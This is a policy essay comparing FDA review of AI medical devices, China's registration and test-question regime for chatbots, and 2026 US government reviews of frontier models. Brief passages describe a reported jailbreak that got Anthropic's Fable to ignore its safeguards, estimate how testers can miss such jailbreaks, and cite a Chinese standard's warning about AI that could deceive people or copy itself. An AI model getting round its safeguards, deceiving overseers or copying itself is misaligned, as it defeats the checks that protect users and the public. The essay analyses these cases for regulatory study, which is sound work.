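The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class, and their makers nearly always use a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness.

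If a device has no predicate but its risk is low or moderate, the company can request *de novo* classification. The company must show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, rather than compare it to an earlier one. In 2018 the FDA granted such a request for IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor looking at the image. Later products can use a *de novo* device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the route most like drug approval because the company must submit clinical studies.

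The 510(k) route requires less evidence because the company only has to match an earlier product, called a predicate, which it can often do without testing the device on new patients. That is reasonable if the predicate was good, but Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, points out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Suppose the first device finds 95% of tumors, and reviewers accept any new device whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below its predicate's. After ten generations, a device could find only 85%, even if every decision followed the rule. Better technology probably outweighs this drift in most cases, but the similarity requirement alone doesn't prevent it.

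The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, found that 96.2% came through 510(k), 40 devices through the *de novo* route and 21 through premarket approval. The agency warns that the list is incomplete because it finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Authorizations rose from 114 in 2020 to 335 in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The median time from submission to clearance in 2025 was 142 days. The FDA usually decides a 510(k) within 90 days and aims to decide a *de novo* request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

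### What companies tested

Of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024, 505 had a clinical performance study reported in public documents, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Another 218 had no such study, and the information was missing for the other 180.

Few companies went on to test whether their devices helped patients. Lunde searched trial registries and medical journals for 1,357 devices and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which collects new data according to a plan. Twelve had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been studied for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. A program can read scans accurately and still do little good, for instance if most of the tumors it finds would never have caused harm.

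These counts don't show that the other devices fail. The FDA's summaries leave out most of what companies submit, and demanding a study of death rates would be excessive for software that measures the size of an organ. The gap in evidence matters more for software that changes which patients get treated.

### What the recalls show

If the FDA were clearing many bad devices, we would expect some to be recalled. A recall can mean anything from removing a product to issuing a software fix, so it is a sign of a problem but doesn't prove that the clearance was a false approval.

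Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended.

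About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may be because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Even allowing for this, the risk of recall fell with age, from about 3.4% of devices in their first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch products too quickly.

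Hardware is another possible explanation. Large public companies such as GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers sell scanners as well as software, and a scanner has more parts that can fail. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. A widely sold product also has more users who might notice a fault.

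Hardware and other differences may explain much of the apparent benefit of clinical testing too. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features of the devices, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Companies seem to recall devices without clinical studies more often, but it isn't clear how many of those recalls better testing would have prevented.

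A health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' higher count.

Recalls are also a poor measure of the errors that would matter most. If a program overlooks a tumor and the radiologist relies on it, the patient's family will know the diagnosis came late but may never learn that software contributed. Officials therefore have little reason to be overcautious about clearing such programs.

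Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. They don't mention that with expiry, officials who are reluctant to withdraw a product would only have to let its clearance lapse.

### Software that changes after clearance

American device law is mostly designed for products that stay the same after the FDA reviews them. A company that makes a significant change generally has to file again, which is awkward for AI developers who may want to retrain their software several times a year.

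In 2022 Congress authorized a way around this, the *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. A tumor detector's plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner as long as the program still found at least 94% of the tumors in a fixed set of test images. A change outside the plan could still need a new review.

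By IntuitionLabs' count, only about 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Writing one requires predicting how a product will develop, and some companies may find it easier to file again when needed.

### The January 2026 guidance

In 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from FDA regulation. Under that law, a program that gives recommendations to a doctor isn't a device if it meets certain conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. In 2022 the FDA interpreted these conditions strictly, and its critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

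On January 6, 2026, the FDA said it would no longer enforce the device rules against programs that give a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. On the same day it said it would not focus on general wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. It also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

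Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. In *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), the law firm Honigman argues that the changes add some flexibility but are not wholesale revisions.

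Three months later the FDA refused to go further and grant a 510(k) exemption for several kinds of program that detect disease or sort urgent scans. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, had requested the exemption, which would have let a manufacturer with one clearance skip review for later products of the same type. RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that this would let entirely new products into clinics without review.

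The FDA replied that a past clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in developing such software, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It also cited the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The exemption would have helped established companies more than new ones, so an agency that served the established ones would probably have granted it.

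### Devices built on language models

By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that used generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA may have been too cautious, or companies may have submitted few such products. A company can also avoid FDA review, because the agency's authority over a product depends on its intended use. General-purpose software doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms.

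In August the agency published a discussion paper on how to regulate these devices. One option it raises is accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This is in tension with the April letter, which cited the weakness of such monitoring as a reason to keep reviewing much simpler software.

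Under a pilot program called TEMPO, the FDA lets selected companies offer devices to Medicare patients without premarket authorization while they collect data on the results. The agency says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Two of the first four devices use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One, from the company Limbic, treats anxiety and depression through phone calls with an AI voice agent that a clinician oversees.

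The FDA can withdraw its permission if something goes wrong, but ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that the agency has not defined how much evidence a company needs to enter the pilot or how long the permission lasts. Officials take less personal risk than with an ordinary approval, since none of them has to certify that the product works.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include AI model developers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for how their devices perform. At present, a doctor who follows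 bad advice from a program may get the blame, which shields both the developer and the FDA.

### Reasons for the leniency

Light review is sensible for many of these devices, because a doctor usually checks the output and more than 90% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study had no recall. Delay can also do harm. Suppose radiologists find 85% of the 5,000 cancers in a screening program each year, and a new AI device would raise that to 88%. During a two-year trial, radiologists would miss 300 cancers that they would have found with the device. But if doctors came to rely on the device too much and detection fell to 84%, they would miss 50 more cancers every year than they did before, and without a trial this might go unnoticed.

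Much of the leniency comes from the law. Congress told the FDA to clear devices that are substantially equivalent to existing ones, so the agency has little basis for rejecting one for lack of evidence that it saves lives. It does have some discretion, because it can demand performance data during a 510(k) review. In 2024 GAO recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress has since asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices after sale.

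The agency's leaders chose to make the changes of January 2026. The changes helped industry, and issuing them without public comment made them harder to challenge. But a desire to deregulate is enough to explain them, and a looser reading of the 2016 law may be closer to what Congress intended. The agency also refused Harrison.ai's petition, and overall the evidence that industry has captured it is fairly weak. There is better support for the criticism that the law lets companies sell devices that influence treatment without finding out whether patients do better.

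### Lessons for general-purpose models

An AI approval body might copy the 510(k) test and clear any model that resembled its predecessor. This would speed up reviews of minor updates, but developers release new models largely to offer abilities the old ones lacked. A model that had learned to find flaws in banking software would raise different safety questions from its predecessor, even if its design had barely changed. Reviewers would therefore need to test that the two models had similar abilities before using the faster process.

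Change control plans would be useful for routine updates, such as making a model cheaper to run. They work best when a product has one task and an agreed measure of success, like the share of tumors it finds. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and further training could give it a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include in the plan.

The recall figures are less applicable to general-purpose AI. They cover devices that have narrow purposes, are usually used under a doctor's supervision, and mostly harm one patient at a time when they fail. A 6% recall rate may be tolerable for software that reads scans, but it is little help in estimating the chance that a general-purpose model will help someone attack a power grid.

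The FDA's reliance on intended use would be the worst feature for an AI approval body to copy. A developer can truthfully say that its model is not intended for hacking even if the model is good at it. The body would have to decide which models need approval based on what they can do.

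## China's registration of chatbots and other generative AI

China has run an approval system for general-purpose chatbots since August 15, 2023, whereas the FDA reviews AI devices that mostly do one job each. Before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file the results with the government. The agency in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices what people say on the Chinese internet. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, buys their products and wants them to compete with American companies.

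### How the rules were made

China's AI rules grew out of a concern about news. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes how Toutiao, an app whose algorithms choose stories for each reader, threatened the Communist Party's ability to set a single narrative. Face-swap videos then caught the public's attention and led regulators to consider deepfakes. Between 2017 and 2020, regulators adopted stopgap measures for particular products and asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to study the options.

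This process produced two regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media. They established a registry of algorithms, which Sheehan considers a cornerstone of the system. So when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the CAC already had a filing procedure it could extend to chatbots and a habit of judging AI by its effect on public opinion.

The CAC published a strict draft in April 2023 and a much milder final version in July. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of what their models produced, while the final version only requires them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The draft gave a company three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content, but the final version sets no deadline. The draft also required companies to suspend users who broke the law, while the final version lets them warn those users or limit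 what they can do instead. It exempts models that companies or universities use for their own work.

Angela Huyue Zhang thinks the final text was a compromise between the CAC and other parts of the government that wanted AI to grow (*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Six other agencies signed it, including the main economic planning body. The pressure Zhang describes came from inside the state, so it isn't clear evidence of regulatory capture, though companies may well have lobbied the ministries that took their side.

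### The filing procedure

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot that can discuss the news presumably needs to file, while a tool that only removes photo backgrounds might not.

The company first assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, explains how to do the assessment. For each requirement, the company records whether it conforms and attaches evidence. If it does not conform, it must explain what it has done so far and how it will comply later. If the company does its own assessment, at least three responsible people must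 sign the report: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. One person may sign in two of these roles.

The company then applies through the CAC's local office, and the national office completes the filing. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only needs to register with the local office. Under the 2024 document, anyone using another company's model must choose a filed one, which makes it hard to build a Chinese chatbot on a foreign model. Once an app is running, it must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

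The official Chinese term means "filing" rather than "licensing", but Zhang considers the process a licensing requirement because companies had to complete it before launch. Lawyers told her that it became easier in late 2023, when many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. For those companies, the system may have been closer to a disclosure rule than to approval.

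### The test questions

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) made the technical document a national standard, which took effect in November 2025. The standard sets out three tests of a model's answers.

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
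|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

Companies should update these banks every month. They should also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords and update it weekly. They can't train on a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or "unhealthy".

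The model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and answer all others. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The standard is better designed than most approval rules in that it penalizes refusing too much as well as too little.

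The pass marks are averages, which is a weakness. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in the first bank, the suggested minimum, concern inciting people to overthrow the state. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, so a model that failed all 25 and passed everything else would score 97.5%. CAC officials would probably notice such a model despite its score. But an average is a poor test for rare, severe dangers that officials are not already looking for.

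Companies that have to pass the tests also helped write them. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the 2025 standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. American offshore regulators similarly took technical rules from the oil industry's main lobbying group. The companies know the technology best, but they have an interest in tests they can pass.

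### Political content and physical danger

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, harming the national image, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover harm to individuals' rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

None of the 31 is about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Answers that give such help might fall under a broad category such as endangering national security, but companies don't have to include any questions that test for them. One sentence in the 2024 document urged companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to the possible use of AI to create malware or biological and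 chemical weapons. The document had no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard dropped the sentence.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard's *Draft for Feedback* (2024) and concluded that the draft mainly aimed to stop models from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable. In an academic article, Zou and Zhang also identify the safety of information content as a particular concern of the 2023 measures.

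The exemption for private use fits this aim, because a subversive chatbot does no political damage until the public can talk to it. But a model that is good at finding software flaws could do damage while only its developer was using it, and the 2023 measures would not require a filing at that stage.

The CAC does regulate some harms that have little to do with politics. In April 2026, it and four other agencies issued rules for companion chatbots, treating emotional dependence as a separate risk, according to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation. Companies must also protect children and personal data.

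### Approvals, waiting times and penalties

Two weeks after the 2023 rules took effect, the CAC let 11 companies launch their services. By January 2024 it had approved more than 40 models and related applications, while the founder of Baidu counted 238 large models in the country. The CAC hadn't necessarily refused the other 200 or so, because models for research or use inside businesses did not need approval.

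Approvals then accelerated. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748, which implies about 300 by the end of 2024. The latest figures, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), put the total at 1,245 by October 31, 2026, 497 more than ten months earlier. By then, local offices had also registered 955 apps built on filed models, up from 435 at the end of 2025.

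The pace also rose during 2026. The CAC added 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October.

Companies in Beijing wait about two months on average to register, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which covers a press conference by city officials. The officials credited individual guidance for each company. The FDA takes more than twice as long to clear a typical AI device, though Beijing's figure may not count the time companies spend preparing.

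Foreign companies can wait much longer. Apple released its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but did not get Chinese approval until July 2026, as Tate (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. Some of the delay may have come from adapting the product and finding partners, reportedly Alibaba and Baidu, so the gap doesn't show how long the CAC itself took.

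The CAC's notices list the services that completed the process but not those that failed or gave up, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. The best-known blocks involved foreign technology. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple later had to remove about 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

Under the 2023 measures, penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a company that has committed a crime can be prosecuted. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, summarizes the results of the first phase of an enforcement campaign, which the CAC announced in July 2026. The CAC had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products, over six times the number of services and apps that had completed filing or registration by October. It had also removed over six million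 pieces of illegal information. The action may often have been minor, but the figures suggest that many products reach the public without approval or break the rules after getting it.

### Zhang's argument and the burden on small firms

Zhang argues that China is lenient toward its AI companies because it depends on them for growth. The economy was weak in 2023, and more than 20% of young people were unemployed that June. An earlier crackdown on technology companies had cut their market value by more than $1 trillion and frightened investors. American limits on chip exports gave the government another reason not to slow its own companies. The harm from AI had also not yet threatened political stability. She wrote that, as of early 2024, the authorities had not used any of the new AI laws to hold a Chinese AI company liable for an infringement.

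The filing figures since then support her argument, although the 2026 campaign shows that the CAC can act on a large scale. Local governments also treat approvals as an achievement. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government boasts that the city has 30% of the country's registered models. Officials whose cities compete for first place have a reason to help applicants pass.

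Other experts, some of whom Zhang cites, worry that the rules hold back Chinese innovation. Lawyers found the security assessment stricter and slower than earlier ones for online services. Compliance costs burden small companies most, because the question banks and keyword lists have the same minimum size for everyone. If complying costs $200,000 a year, that is a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $1 million, but only 0.02% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion. Registering an app built on a filed model is cheaper, but it makes the startup dependent on a larger company that could become its competitor. Zhang accepts that the licensing requirement is one reason many Chinese startups have looked for customers abroad.

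The rules also limit what people can learn and say. Chinese technologists joked that they had to teach machines both how to speak and how not to. A user who gets an evasive answer about a protest can't easily tell what the chatbot would otherwise have said, so the loss is as hard to see as the benefit of a drug that never reached patients. The CAC may count the evasion as a success, but judged by the public's interests, it is too cautious.

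The legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, defends China's practice of responding quickly to particular problems instead of regulating AI in the abstract. (Someone of the same name helped draft both versions of the standard.) This approach avoids burdening companies over dangers that may never appear, but it works less well when the first instance of a danger could be a disaster.

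These positions are largely compatible. Zhang is mainly describing how easily large companies get to market, and the critics are describing limits on what those companies' products may say and the burden of compliance on everyone else. A system can let Alibaba launch a chatbot quickly and still censor it heavily.

### Blame without a free press

The argument that officials are overcautious depends on the public finding out when they approve something harmful. The Chinese government can suppress an embarrassing story, so its officials have less to fear from newspapers than from their superiors, who care a great deal about political content. Anyone can ask a chatbot a forbidden question and take a screenshot of the answer, and the filing number makes it easy to trace who approved the service. A slight rise in fraud would be much harder to trace to an approval.

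An approval body in this position can be strict about what its sponsor fears and lax about most other things. The Chinese tests fit that prediction, but they may also have a simpler explanation. The CAC's main job is controlling online information, and other agencies deal with fraud or dangerous pathogens. Chinese models were also less capable in 2023, so leaving out tests for weapons probably added little risk at the time. It is harder to explain why the 2025 standard dropped even the warning, because the models had improved by then.

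Some harms come to light despite censorship, and officials respond to some complaints that are not political. Public attention to face-swap videos helped bring about the deepfake rules. But Zhang warns that bad news is slow to reach China's leaders, who then react forcefully when a problem has become hard to reverse. She cites Covid and the property market as examples. Companies could therefore enjoy years of leniency and then face a sudden crackdown. Most of the harm from that leniency would occur before leaders knew about it.

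## US government review of frontier AI models in 2026

China set up its approval system in a published regulation, but the United States started reviewing frontier models in June 2026 under an executive order that called the reviews voluntary. Within four weeks, government action had led one leading company to take two models offline and another to hold back a public launch.

The policy grew out of concern about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was a breakthrough in cybersecurity, which meant it could also help attackers. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The order contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on reviews authorizes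 a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Thirty days is short compared with the ten months the FDA usually allows for reviewing a drug, but AI companies release models much more often. If a new model leads the field for four months before a rival overtakes it, a 30-day wait uses up a quarter of that lead. The developer loses less if its rivals also wait. The weakness of voluntary reviews is that a company can refuse to wait and gain an advantage over those that cooperate, which gives the government a reason to pressure it.

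### The withdrawal of Fable

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology, to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, the controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic said complying was so complicated that it had to shut the models down, so Americans lost access too.

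The government's concern was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Another private organization had raised it, and the public learned of it only through the press. Anthropic said officials had already tested the model and assured the company that it was safe. According to the Cato Institute, the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. After some weeks, Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which send requests to a weaker model more often.

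There are fairly good reasons to think the danger was real. Anthropic itself had warned about what Mythos could do. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Fable's new safeguards also suggest there was something to fix, although a company losing money every day might agree to restrictions it considered pointless.

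If officials did test Fable before its release, they could have missed the jailbreak even with careful testing. Suppose each attempt to break a model's safeguards has a 1-in-100,000 chance of working. Testers who make 5,000 attempts have about a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak, while users who make a million attempts will almost certainly find one, so officials who review a model before release still need the power to act afterward.

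Officials could restrict Fable after its release because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, unlike a model with downloadable weights. They had also never formally approved it, so they could do so without publicly admitting an error. The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, could not ground the plane without such an admission. The lack of a formal approval may have made it easier for officials to act within days and to reverse course a few weeks later.

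The choice of legal tool is harder to defend, because the controls applied only to foreigners and a jailbreak is just as useful to criminals in the United States. The controls stopped Americans from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A company that already checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling the same model to Americans.

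The Cato Institute concludes that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with the tests. The case suggests that passing the tests gives companies no protection, which may worry them more. A company whose product the FDA has approved can at least point to an approval letter.

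### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview for a few trusted partners. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

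The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer, and is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. It must have noticed, but that doesn't prove it agreed out of fear. OpenAI described the preview as part of its ongoing work with the government, and a 12-day delay is consistent with an order that asks for up to 30. A developer might also want a trial run with a few careful customers.

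A staged launch could easily have been the right decision. Suppose immediate access for everyone would have been worth $50 million a day more to users than the preview was, so the 12-day delay cost them $600 million. Suppose also that attackers could have used flaws in the partners' software to cause $20 billion in damage. The delay would then have been worthwhile if it had at least a 3% chance of preventing such an attack by giving the partners time to fix those flaws. Outsiders can't tell whether the true chance was 10% or 0.1%, because the government never explained what it was worried about.

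Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 knew it was delayed, and Altman told them who was responsible. Patients often don't know that they are waiting for an unapproved drug, or who is responsible for the delay. A false refusal of a popular AI model is therefore more visible than most, at least when the developer already has millions of users and is willing to complain. Customers would not know about a delay if the government requested it privately and the company agreed before announcing anything.

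### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. In February it was negotiating a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, and it wanted the terms to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. The administration was still defending the designation in federal court that summer.

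A company's demand for contract terms is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it is little evidence of whether the company's products are open to sabotage. The designation therefore looks more like punishment than a judgment about risk. The designation also gave people a reason to doubt the government's motives when the government restricted the same company's models four months later.

### Selective enforcement

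Critics suspect that Anthropic was subject to selective enforcement, in which an agency treats some firms strictly and others leniently for reasons unrelated to risk. Such an agency makes false refusals for firms it dislikes and false approvals for firms it likes, so making it stricter or more lenient across the board would not solve the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the government's relationship with each company affected how it treated them. It used legal force against Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court, but only made a request to OpenAI, which had just signed a contract with it. It has not published evidence that Anthropic's Fable was more dangerous than OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But Fable was already in public use when the jailbreak was reported, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so a request was enough. The government also lifted the controls on Fable within weeks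 and invited Anthropic to join a White House accord in September.

Two cases can prove little about whether officials are biased, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that officials are biased against Anthropic and in favor of OpenAI. Biased officials would restrict an Anthropic model on thin evidence 80% of the time and an OpenAI model 20% of the time, while unbiased officials would restrict either one 40% of the time. The observer should raise the estimated chance of bias to 67% after the action against Fable, then lower it back to 50% after the delay of GPT-5.6.

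These numbers are disputable, especially since OpenAI was treated more leniently. Matched cases would be better evidence. The charge of selective enforcement would be much stronger if someone reported an equally serious jailbreak in a rival's model and the government took no action against that model. Finding such cases would require a record of the jailbreaks reported to the government and how officials responded to each one.

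Selective enforcement could do harm even if officials never blocked a model unfairly. The Center for American Progress points out that the government can influence who gets early access, and imagines it treating the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, as a trusted partner before an election. It also imagines officials secretly requiring changes to what a model says before allowing its release. These abuses are hypothetical, but Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and a private request would be hard to detect. The Cato Institute shares the concern, because AI models produce speech and officials may be tempted to punish speech they dislike. China already requires chatbots to pass political tests, although it does so openly.

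### The unpublished framework

The executive order also required the government to write a framework for the reviews. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not release it. By September 3 federal agencies had been sued, and critics were complaining that the agencies had revealed very little about how they test models (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The critics included Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power.

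The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies that follow it may share models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) The Center describes the covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available today, so a model that counts as frontier in August might not in December, and a small developer can't easily tell whether it needs to do anything.

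There is a decent argument for keeping some of the details secret, because a published list of the tests for hacking or biological weapons could help developers train their models to pass and could show attackers what to look for. But that argument doesn't apply to which companies are covered, how long a review takes, which office decides or how to appeal. China publishes its pass marks and the names of the services that complete its process, while letting each company keep its own bank of questions.

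Secrecy also makes it almost impossible to judge whether the reviews are too strict or too lenient. No statute sets a standard for them, and the closest substitute is a document that neither the government's critics nor its defenders can read. If officials approved GPT-5.6 after a careful and skeptical review, they have no way to prove it.

The Cato Institute regards FDA-style approval as deeply flawed and wrong for AI, but thinks the current system is worse in some respects. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress defined, and companies can challenge its reasoning. An AI company that receives a private request from the government can only agree, negotiate, or refuse and risk the consequences. Anthropic fought the supply chain designation in court but settled the export controls by negotiation, perhaps because a lawsuit would have kept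 Fable offline for longer.

### The federal testing center

The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, might have provided the missing technical judgment, but the case against Fable apparently included no expert report from CAISI or anyone else. The government could restrict a model whether or not its own testers had found anything wrong with it. At the FDA, by contrast, reviewers normally evaluate a product before leaders make a decision, though leaders sometimes overrule them.

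In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). By then the center was apparently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A president is entitled to know what federal testers have found, and may need to know quickly for national security reasons. The informality is more worrying, because an official who suggests changes to a finding in conversation may leave no record.

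Testing frontier models is a fairly small job for an approval body. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks the government could test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. If each lab released four major models a year and each review took one team 30 days, the reviews would take 600 team-days a year, which two teams could handle if the releases were evenly spaced. If all five labs released a model in the same month, the center would need five teams, or some models would have to wait.

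Finding experts to review models may be harder than paying them, since the labs want to hire the same people. But the FDA authorized 335 AI medical devices in 2025, and an AI approval body that reviewed 20 models a year could examine each one much more closely than the FDA examines each device.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed a separate agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said outside auditors would check the companies' work and directors would independently review the auditors' reports. He called the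 accord "a start" (The Hitavada 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*).

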